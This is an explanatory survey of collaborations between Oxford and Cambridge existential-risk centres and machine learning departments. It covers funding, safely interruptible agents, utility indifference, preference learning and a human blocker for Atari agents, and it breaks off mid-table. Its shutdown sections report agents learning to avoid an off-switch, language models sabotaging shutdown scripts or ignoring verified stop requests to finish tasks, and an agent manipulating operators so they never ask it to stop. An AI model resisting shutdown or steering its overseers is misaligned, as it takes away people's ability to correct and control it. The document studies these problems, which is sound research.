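# Technical collaborations between existential-risk centres and machine learning departments at Oxford and Cambridge

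## The three centres and the departments beside them

Between 2005 and 2023, Oxford and Cambridge housed three research centres with an interest in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). All three came to treat advanced artificial intelligence as a main subject, and both universities also had departments whose staff designed and analysed learning algorithms.

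Collaboration between the centres and the departments looks natural. The departments had the mathematics, programming skill and doctoral students to work on the centres' questions about how AI systems might go wrong, and from 2015 the centres had money to spend on those questions. How much technical work did they do together, and why did they not do more?

### The centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money James Martin gave through the interdisciplinary Oxford school now named after him. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's account, Sandberg (2024) recalls that it began with three salaried researchers besides the director. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. They came from philosophy, mathematics, economics and computer science, but FHI worked in a humanities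 setting. Its first large project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and in its early years it shared offices with the ethicists of the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The institute closed in April 2024.

CSER's founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, announced the centre in 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. Price asked FHI for help, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spent part of his time setting up the new centre and became its first executive director. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 progress report, Tallinn's seed donation paid for the setup work, and Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities acted as host. The first big grant application, to the European Research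 Council, was in the names of Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta, none of whom worked on machine learning.

CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. The full-time team later grew to fourteen (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *About us*) and divided its attention between biological risks, environmental risks, AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The four recruits introduced in one report (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2020) reflected this range: a geoscientist, an engineer from the energy and water sectors, a molecular biologist and one computer scientist, John Burden.

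CFI grew out of a proposal that Ó hÉigeartaigh and others developed at CSER. Its remit extended beyond catastrophe to nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that Price would lead the centre with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering. The centre would have branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, with about ten new postdoctoral posts spread across disciplines and sites. CFI opened in October 2016. Since 2023 it and CSER have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also has a third centre. In May 2026 the *Academic staff* page for the whole institute listed 27 people.

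The centres were closely tied to one another. Bostrom ran FHI and CFI's Oxford branch, Price had co-founded CSER and directed CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had moved from Oxford to Cambridge. Their ties to machine learning departments were weaker. Only CFI started with a machine learning professor among its directors.

### The departments

Machine learning is a way of programming computers to improve at a task through experience, usually by finding patterns in data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. At Cambridge, much of this work took place in the Department of Engineering, where Ghahramani belonged to the Machine Learning Group. *Artificial intelligence*, an article from the department dating from about the time of CFI's launch, describes his team's work. The team treated learning as the reduction of uncertainty. A system's uncertainty should fall as it receives data, and the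 system should report how much uncertainty it has. One product was the Automatic Statistician, which looks for statistically significant patterns in a dataset and reports its confidence in them in ordinary language. Adrian Weller, who worked with Ghahramani, studied how to make a system's decisions intelligible and what happens when it meets conditions that its training did not cover.

These interests already overlapped with those of people worried about AI risk, and Weller's theme became one of CFI's projects. The other natural partner at Cambridge was the Computer Laboratory, the university's computer science department.

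Oxford spread machine learning over three departments. Computer Science housed Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML), Yarin Gal's group, and Engineering Science and Statistics also had machine learning researchers. All three departments belong to the university's division for mathematical, physical and life sciences, while Philosophy, and therefore FHI, came under Humanities. Researchers who wanted to cross between the two divisions had no shared head of department, teaching programme or budget to make it easy.

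### When technical AI safety arrived, and what it cost

Technical AI safety research uses mathematics, algorithms and experiments to make AI systems do what their designers intend and remain open to correction. It is distinct from AI governance, which studies what laws, companies and states should do. FHI members had discussed danger from AI for years before either became a line of work there. That began to change in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Armstrong had already written an FHI technical report on making an AI system indifferent to certain facts about the world, which Sandberg's bibliography dates to 2010.

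Two people were too few for a research programme, and many AI practitioners doubted that there was any science in the subject. Sandberg writes that FHI members began taking part in AI conferences and publishing there partly in answer to this scepticism. Co-authors in a computer science department would have helped them do this.

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, added $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015). Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won funding. The launch notice put the round at about $7 million, but the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million. The largest award, $1.5 million (roughly £1 million), went jointly to FHI and CSER for a Strategic Artificial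 Intelligence Research Centre. Five months later the Leverhulme Trust announced its grant for CFI.

| Years | Funder | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | FHI | £1.3m | Founding support |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | FHI | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | FHI | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
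| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | FHI and CSER | $1.5m | Strategic AI Research Centre |
| 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | CFI | £10m over ten years | Opportunities and challenges of AI |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6m | Unrestricted |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3m | Unrestricted; a large part remained unspent |

The announcements of the joint centre differ on how much technical work was intended. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) promised "policy and technical research", and in it Bostrom spoke of computer scientists and mathematicians working alongside philosophers and policy analysts. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) repeated the phrase, but then quoted an abstract that mentions only long-term impacts, strategic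 implications and policy responses. The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's list of winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, is about policies for governments and industry leaders to enact and proposes no algorithms or experiments.

The job advertisements are better evidence, because they show how FHI meant to spend the grant. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) listed three research fellowships in the new centre, one technical, one in policy and one in strategy. The technical fellow would have a background in computer science, mathematics or statistics, and would advance research on the "control problem" of keeping a very capable AI system under human control. If the posts cost about the same, a third of the grant, or about $500,000, was for technical work.

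The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that two FHI researchers also won their own grants in that round. Owain Evans proposed algorithms that infer what people want from their choices, even when those people plan badly or procrastinate. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for deciding which kinds of AI safety work to fund first. Sandberg puts FHI's total from the round at $1.8 million, which leaves about $300,000 for the pair if that total includes the whole joint-centre grant. Only Evans's project was technical in the sense of producing new algorithms. On these figures, technical work accounted for less than $800,000, under half of the money. This estimate is rough because none of the announcements breaks down the joint grant, but it would have to be far off for the programme to have been mainly technical.

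Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, was on the same list of winners. He won funding to draft a code of ethics for AI research with colleagues from philosophy and applied ethics, while Evans, at an institute in the philosophy faculty, won his for algorithms. Weller, in Cambridge, had a one-year project on AI agents that police other AI agents. So departmental researchers were willing to work on safety and ethics, and they could get funding for it directly, without going through a centre.

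For CFI the technical share is harder to estimate. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price counted ten projects and said some had a strong technical focus, such as aligning AI with human values and building fair, trustworthy and interpretable learning systems. Others, on democracy or on the stories people tell about AI, belonged to the humanities and social sciences. CFI's ten million pounds over ten years also came to only a million a year, shared among ten projects and four universities. Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI were unrestricted, so from 2017 FHI could largely choose its own balance between technical and other work, within the hiring its faculty allowed.

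### Rewards and policies

Much of the technical work at the centres concerned reinforcement learning, in which a programmer trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) by trial and error. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) gives a numerical score to each action *a* in each situation *s*, and so defines what the training aims at. A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time.

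Suppose a robot works in a corridor with a stack of parcels at one end and a door at the other, two steps away. Its designer wants the parcels at the door. The reward function gives 10 points each time the robot sets a parcel down at the door and subtracts 1 point for each step. The robot starts at the door. One policy is to walk to the stack, carry a parcel back, and repeat. Each round trip takes four steps and earns 6 points, so ten trips earn 60.

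A second policy is to fetch one parcel, set it down, and then lift it and set it down on the same spot nine more times. The first trip earns 6 points and each repetition earns 10, since it involves no walking, for a total of 96 points with one parcel delivered. If the learning algorithm finds this policy, it will select it over the first. The algorithm has worked correctly, and the fault is in the reward function, which scored setting parcels down when the designer wanted them moved.

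In a corridor, the designer would notice the gap and rewrite the rule. Safety researchers worry about agents capable enough to find such gaps where nobody is looking, or to find that being switched off and corrected reduces their reward. Researchers can state these problems exactly and study them with theorems or experiments, which made them suitable for work with a machine learning department.

### What counts as working together

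The usual way to do such work in a British university is through a doctorate, which Oxford calls a DPhil and most other universities a PhD. It consists mainly of one research project, which lasts three or four years and ends in a thesis. The student applies to a department, which decides on admission and appoints a main supervisor, normally an established member of its own academic staff. It can add a second supervisor from elsewhere in the university or from outside. A researcher on a short contract can usually take only the second role, because the main supervisor has to be there when the student finishes. This mattered for FHI, where a researcher could easily leave before a student who had started on the same day finished. Contracts there ran for two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, about 30 per cent of the people on them received an offer of renewal.

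A public research council, the university, a charity or a company may pay a doctoral student's fees and living costs, or the student may use their own savings. The funder and the supervisor can be different, so a centre in a philosophy faculty could fund a doctorate in computer science without having any formal say in it.

As a result, four kinds of connection are easy to confuse. In a co-supervised doctorate, people from both a centre and a department formally supervise the student, help choose the problem and help judge the work. A scholarship pays for the student and may involve no more than that; those that FHI awarded from 2018 went to students in law, zoology and clinical medicine as well as in computer science and engineering. An affiliation gives a researcher a title. In January 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed 18 full-time staff, including administrators,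 and 26 research affiliates, among them the AI researchers David Krueger, Fazl Barez and José Hernández-Orallo. The fourth kind is a desk, which FHI gave to many visitors in its crowded years. Any of these can lead to joint research, and desks probably led to more of it than their formal standing suggests, but only co-supervision commits both sides to a shared piece of work.

Papers can be counted more reliably than connections. A technical output here is a paper, dataset or piece of software whose main contribution is a theorem, an algorithm or an experiment. Work that only uses machine learning does not qualify. For example, 51 participants screened 10,001 abstracts with the help of a learning algorithm for CSER's bibliography of existential risk research, but this is excluded because its main contribution is the bibliography. A joint paper is a technical paper with at least one author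 from a centre and at least one from a university machine learning, computer science, engineering or statistics department in Oxford or Cambridge. Papers written with companies such as DeepMind, or with universities elsewhere, count only if they also meet this definition.

The definition works least well for people who belonged to both a centre and a department. Weller worked in Ghahramani's group and on a CFI project at the same time, so a paper he wrote with a colleague in Engineering might carry both affiliations even if they would have written it had CFI never existed.

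## FHI and DeepMind: agents that can be interrupted

FHI's closest technical partner in the mid-2010s was DeepMind, a Google-owned AI company in London. The partnership is a useful comparison because it shows what a small centre could do with a willing machine learning partner.

In 2016 researchers from FHI and DeepMind met weekly and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes the most recent seminar, at which Laurent Orseau of DeepMind gave an overview of his work on models of agents and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this proposal from Stuart Russell's group, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are. An update from the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) lists monthly seminars continuing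 into 2017 but no weekly meetings. Proximity cannot explain the choice of partner, because Oxford's computer scientists worked within walking distance of FHI, while DeepMind was about an hour away by train.

The best-known result of the partnership was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a paper on how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. The paper lists Laurent Orseau at DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong at both FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. They presented it that June at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading machine learning conference. FHI counted more than 100 press articles about it.

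### Utility indifference

Armstrong had been working on a related problem since at least 2010, when he wrote *Utility indifference*. In its example, the makers of an AI system do not fully understand its motives, so they post a guard with a finger on a detonator. A sufficiently intelligent system that wanted to defect would first take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed changing the utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that the system would gain nothing by doing this.

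Let *X* be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and wire the explosives to go off if *X* = 1. For any given history up to that point, let *U*₁ be the system's average utility if *X* = 1 and *U*₀ its average utility if *X* = 0. Armstrong left the utility *u* unchanged for outcomes with *X* = 0. For outcomes with *X* = 1, he replaced it with

*v* = *u* − *U*₁ + *U*₀.

If the system's expected utility is 10 when the explosives don't go off and 2 when they do, the correction adds 8 to every outcome in which they do, making the expected utility 10 either way. Armstrong proved that a system maximising *v* makes the same decisions before *X* whatever the probability that *X* = 1, so it has no reason to spend effort on the detonator.

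He also saw how the method could fail. The correction requires sorting possible worlds by their histories. People probably could not do this, and leaving it to the AI system would be dangerous. A system that redesigned itself might also keep the correction but undermine it, for instance by valuing defection more highly in worlds where *X* never comes up.

By 2015 Armstrong had turned the correction into "compensatory rewards" for an interrupted agent, and he and three co-authors had used the idea in a paper on corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction from its makers. These methods dealt with one interruption or one change of goals. But an operator may need to stop a reinforcement learning agent many times while it learns, and each stop becomes part of the experience it learns from.

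### How interruptions bias learning

Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it lowers its estimate of the value of outdoor work and may settle on sorting. The reward function was correct, unlike the one for the parcel robot in the corridor, but the human interventions changed the task the robot was learning. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable the button that stops it.

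Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's data would introduce another bias, because the robot would learn from a record in which it never rains. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave another example of the problem when it announced the paper, that of a Mars rover in training on Earth. Engineers put the rover back whenever it strays, but nobody will be on Mars to do so.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Their scheme has three parts. The function *I*(*h*) gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the history *h* calls for an interruption, for instance because the robot is near a cliff or an operator has sent a signal. The interruption policy π<sub>INT</sub> is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping or backing away. The third part, θ, scales the probability of interruption and can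 change over time. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the chance that it takes action *a* is

θ*I*(*h*) π<sub>INT</sub>(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ*I*(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*).

In effect, θ is the probability that the button works when someone presses it. It starts below 1 because an agent that always stops at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it, and so may never learn the best policy. One permitted schedule is θ = 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to a situation and *c* is a constant no larger than 1. With *c* = 1, the button works 90 per cent of the time on the hundredth visit and 99 per cent on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

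The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every *I* and every π<sub>INT</sub>, some sequence of θ rising to 1 gives

*V*\*(*h*) − *V*<sup>π</sup>(*h*) → 0

as time goes on. *V*\* is the expected future reward of the best possible policy, and *V*<sup>π</sup> is that of π. Both assume no further interruptions, but they start from the histories that the interrupted agent has actually lived through. So however often people have stopped the agent, it ends up choosing as well as if nobody would ever stop it again. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap vanish on average over time.

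### Q-learning, Sarsa and the repair

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the algorithm receives a reward *r*, observes the new situation *s*′, and moves its old estimate towards a target:

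- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in *s*′.
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action the agent actually takes next.

If an operator forces the next action, Sarsa uses that action to compute its target, but Q-learning's target stays the same because it depends only on the best action available.

Orseau and Armstrong show the consequences with an example that has two situations, pictured here as indoors and outdoors. Staying indoors earns 0.9 points per step. Working outdoors earns 1 point per step, but an interruption there forces an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, going out is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in for good is worth 1.8.

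If interruptions happen outdoors at least half the time, the step out still earns 1, but the next step earns at most 0.5 on average, which the discount reduces to 0.25. The later steps would add only 0.5 even if each earned a full point. Going out is therefore worth less than 1.75, while staying in is still worth 1.8.

| Algorithm | Learned value of going out | Learned value of staying in | What the robot learns to do |
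|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | Go out |
| Sarsa | Under 1.75 | 1.8 | Stay in |
| Repaired Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | Go out |

The 1.9 is the value of staying in for one step and then going out (0.9 + 0.5 × 2). Just by estimating its rewards accurately, the Sarsa robot has learned to avoid the button by staying indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa by changing one term, so that the algorithm computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy even when an operator's interruption forces the agent's action. They proved that the repaired version, like Q-learning, is safely interruptible. The proofs assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often while its random exploration gradually fades.

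### What the theorems leave out

These results concern how interruptions affect what an agent learns. They do not stop an agent from resisting shutdown if it already knows about the button and plans around it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a policy that is optimal once interruptions are taken into account is, in general, not safely interruptible. In the example, that policy is to stay indoors.

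They also showed that an idealised planner, which no computer could run, could be safe. It learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, and it meets the weaker version of the definition if θ rises slowly. They offered this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It refutes the claim that every such agent must resist, but this planner is safe because its design leaves future interruptions out of its plans. The proof gives no reason to expect other training methods to produce agents like it.

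An agent that takes no account of its off-switch also has no reason to keep the switch working. The 2015 corrigibility paper proposed that agents should tolerate correction, avoid deceiving their programmers, repair broken safety measures and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as they change. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) therefore classed interruptibility as one subproblem of corrigibility.

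DeepMind researchers later extended the analysis to any case where an agent executes a different action from the one it chose. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some learning algorithms ignore such changes, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Q-learning ignores the changes, as does Sarsa when it learns from the action the agent chose. When Sarsa learns from the modified action instead, the survey reports, it tries to disable the off-switch.

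Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of consulting a table of values, could easily be made safe in the same way. Developers now train language models with methods of this kind.

### Shutdown in language models

Language models can read that a shutdown is coming, so they may resist one even if they have never been interrupted. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, reproduced the set-up at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through, the model learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. It made the request immediately in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the instructions warned it beforehand and told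 it to comply, the figure rose to 84 per cent. When the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, the figure reached 100 per cent, even if the model also learned that a newer one would replace it.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did. A critic replied under the post that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the reasoning that worries safety researchers, whether or not the model values its own survival. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement. Clear instructions overrode the behaviour in one setting, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that the same wording would work elsewhere.

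In October 2026, a larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted requests to stop into recorded programming sessions and ran 63,000 trials on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Orseau and Armstrong had also allowed for a digitally signed message as the trigger, so that only people chosen by the designers could interrupt an agent.

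With the check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in conversations recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on the second set. Without the check, its rate there rose to 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent. Some models continued even after confirming the signature, often on the grounds that the task came first. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on the test.

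The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such experiments reveal much about catastrophic risk. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists Orseau and Armstrong's paper among the formal results that people cite against the view that shutdown is hard to secure. Thorstad objects that the leading experiment, a later study of the maths test, covered a single task in which the models could do no significant harm. *ShutdownMod*, published four months afterwards, covers a wider range of tasks, though all are in software. Its low rates support Thorstad's suggestion that clear requests usually work, but the refusals after a successful signature check are harder to attribute to unclear requests.

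### Jan Leike's six months at FHI

FHI also tried to employ its own machine learning researcher. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) announced in a summer update that it had hired Jan Leike as a machine learning research fellow in the Strategic AI Research Centre, its joint venture with CSER. His post appears to be the technical fellowship FHI had advertised the year before. Leike had been a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. He already had a link to DeepMind, since Orseau and Hutter were among his co-authors on a theoretical paper that won him a best student paper award at the 2016 uncertainty conference. That November he published a measure of how thoroughly a reinforcement learning agent has explored its surroundings.

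Leike stayed at FHI for about six months. By the time FHI published its review of 2016, he had moved to DeepMind but kept the title of research associate in Oxford. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he explained that he had chosen FHI to continue the theoretical work of his doctorate. He later came to think that experiments were more valuable, partly because few people were doing them, and that DeepMind was a better place for them. The company employed research engineers to help build and run researchers' models. Its technical safety team was still so small that all three founders interviewed him.

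The joint centre lost Leike, a technical fellow, within months of his appointment, but one departure is weak evidence on whether DeepMind drew work away from the university. In March 2018 Leike said that DeepMind's safety researchers were still collaborating with FHI. He stayed at the company until early 2021, when he joined OpenAI (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*).

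## Owain Evans's group at FHI: learning what people want

Jan Leike left FHI for a company that could give him engineers, but Owain Evans stayed and built a small machine learning group inside the philosophy faculty, staffed mostly by interns. *Curriculum Vitae* (Evans, 2020) lists a doctorate in philosophy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with one supervisor in the philosophy of science and another in machine learning. Evans joined FHI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015 and became a research scientist there in 2017.

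Evans held his Future of Life Institute grant jointly with Andreas Stuhlmüller, then at Stanford. The grant was for $227,212, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, and ran until 2018. Besides designing algorithms that learn from imperfect choices, they wanted to know whether an AI system could learn all human values this way.

The grant paid for little more than one researcher, so the group grew through FHI's internship programme in AI safety and machine learning, which Evans ran. Daniel Filan and David Abel were interns in 2016, and David Krueger worked with the group that year as an outside consultant. William Saunders, Girish Sastry and Neal Jean followed in 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), in which the institute also invited more people with a machine learning background to apply.

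Evans's website lists 15 co-authors on his technical papers and software from 2015 to 2018, and only one of them, Sebastian Schulze, appears to have belonged to an Oxford science department. Evans says he mentored ten of the 15. Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman were at Stanford, and Leike was at FHI and then DeepMind. The other departmental link from this period was a 2019 workshop paper with Yarin Gal's group.

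Evans presented the work to Oxford's machine learning researchers at Frank Wood's probabilistic programming seminar in 2015 and at a machine learning workshop in 2017. He also presented it at CFI in Cambridge. These talks led to very few joint papers.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function from someone's behaviour instead of being given one. This is attractive because people, like the parcel robot's designer, often fail to write down what they want, but their choices carry information about it.

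The inference needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Most researchers assumed that people choose the best action apart from random slips. In the standard formula, a person in situation *s* takes action *a* with probability proportional to

e<sup>α EU(*s*, *a*)</sup>,

where EU is the expected utility of the action and α measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows it approaches perfection. The algorithm then applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of any set of preferences that would have made the observed choices likely.

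Systematic mistakes, unlike random slips, don't average out over many observations. If someone smokes every day but wishes they could stop, an algorithm of this kind infers that they want to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, addressed this by adding two kinds of systematic mistake, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, to the model of the person.

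For the second they used hyperbolic discounting, a standard psychological account of impulsiveness. It divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the discounting. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) beats $100 in 30 days ($3.23). On the thirtieth day the person will change their mind and take the $100.

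In one of their scenarios, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café and ends up in a donut shop that she passes on the way. Suppose a meal at the café is worth 20 to her and a donut 10, the shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps further on. With *k* = 1 and delays in steps, her valuations are:

| Where Alice is | Donut shop | Vegetarian café | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 20/6 = 3.3 | Heads for the café |
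| At the door of the donut shop | 10/1 = 10 | 20/3 = 6.7 | Goes in for a donut |

With α = 1, an algorithm that ignores discounting calculates that a person with these preferences would choose the donut about once in 22,000 times. It therefore nearly rules out Alice's true preference for the café and infers that she prefers donuts. An algorithm that allows for discounting gives the same choice at the door a probability of 97 per cent, so a preference for the café remains a good explanation.

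Economists would call Alice "naive" because she does not foresee her change of mind. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes would foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues' program covered both types and a range of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and values of α, and inferred them all together. If a third restaurant was closed, for instance, the program allowed for the possibility that the person had been walking towards it without knowing it was closed.

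In one test, the person chose the donut shop in two of three episodes and took the long way round to the café in the other. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the café visit only as a mistake.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54 per cent (±7 points) thought the person preferred the café. This is compatible with an even split, so it supports the method only weakly. Another experiment gave a better result. In it, 120 people rated explanations for a single walk, and those about yielding to temptation or avoiding it scored highest. But this agreement does not show that the program had found anyone's real preferences, because the walkers were imaginary.

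A follow-up paper extended the approach to people who plan only a few steps ahead. Evans, Stuhlmüller, Filan and the software engineer John Salvatier then wrote an online textbook about the approach, with an open-source library, which they hoped would attract programmers to AI safety.

### A theorem about goals and mistakes

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which mistakes their program would allow for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that no algorithm can work out both what people want and where they go wrong from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations. Sören Mindermann was affiliated with the University of Toronto but did the work at FHI.

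Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assumed that the algorithm is given all of π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so more observation could not help.

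Many pairs fit any given policy, and three of them are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces π whatever the reward function.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational. Here the reward function, *R*<sub>π</sub>, gives 1 point for the action that π selects and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
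- The person wants the opposite, −*R*<sub>π</sub>, and their planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations with Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the thing. Now take any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the behaviour, including the true one, and the shortest program that prints it. One short extra instruction applies *p* to *R*, which gives π. Another wraps π up as one of the three absurd pairs. Therefore

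*K*(absurd pair) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the extra instructions. Since this holds for every pair that fits, it holds for the simplest. The absurd explanations are within *c* of being the simplest possible, and Occam's razor cannot remove them.

A second, shorter argument uses a planner −*p* that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Someone who pursues *R* with planner *p* behaves exactly like someone who pursues −*R* with planner −*p*, and the two descriptions differ in length by little more than a pair of minus signs.

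Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate such a reversal with a poker game. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

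The proof depends on the programming language used to measure length. In a contrived language the true explanation could have a one-character description, so Armstrong and Mindermann had to assume a "reasonable" language, in which the extra instructions are short. They also conjectured, with arguments from psychology, that the explanation people would recognise as sensible is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways someone's idea of a fair price. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation might tie with the absurd ones, but the algorithm could still mistake the reversed reward function for the true one.

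The programs of Evans and colleagues avoid the theorem's result by ruling out most planners from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's goals and lapses, and the open problem is to find a small set that suffices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a positive result for a narrow case. When a person makes separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, an algorithm can learn exactly how they weigh one type of error against the other, even if their decisions are not optimal.

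### A human who blocks mistakes

Agents also learn little about disasters from observing people, who rarely demonstrate them. Trial and error is worse, because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to avoid a catastrophe only after causing it or something similar. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues put a person between the agent and its environment. Saunders and Sastry, the two FHI interns, took this role themselves.

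The overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down video game for about four and a half hours. If the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The group wanted the agent to learn from being stopped, whereas Orseau and Armstrong had designed their interruptions not to affect what the agent learned. The group then trained a neural network, the "blocker", on the record of what the overseer had blocked. The blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

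The group chose three Atari games and defined what counted as a catastrophe in each. An overseer could avert any of these catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | With no oversight | With the human and then the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
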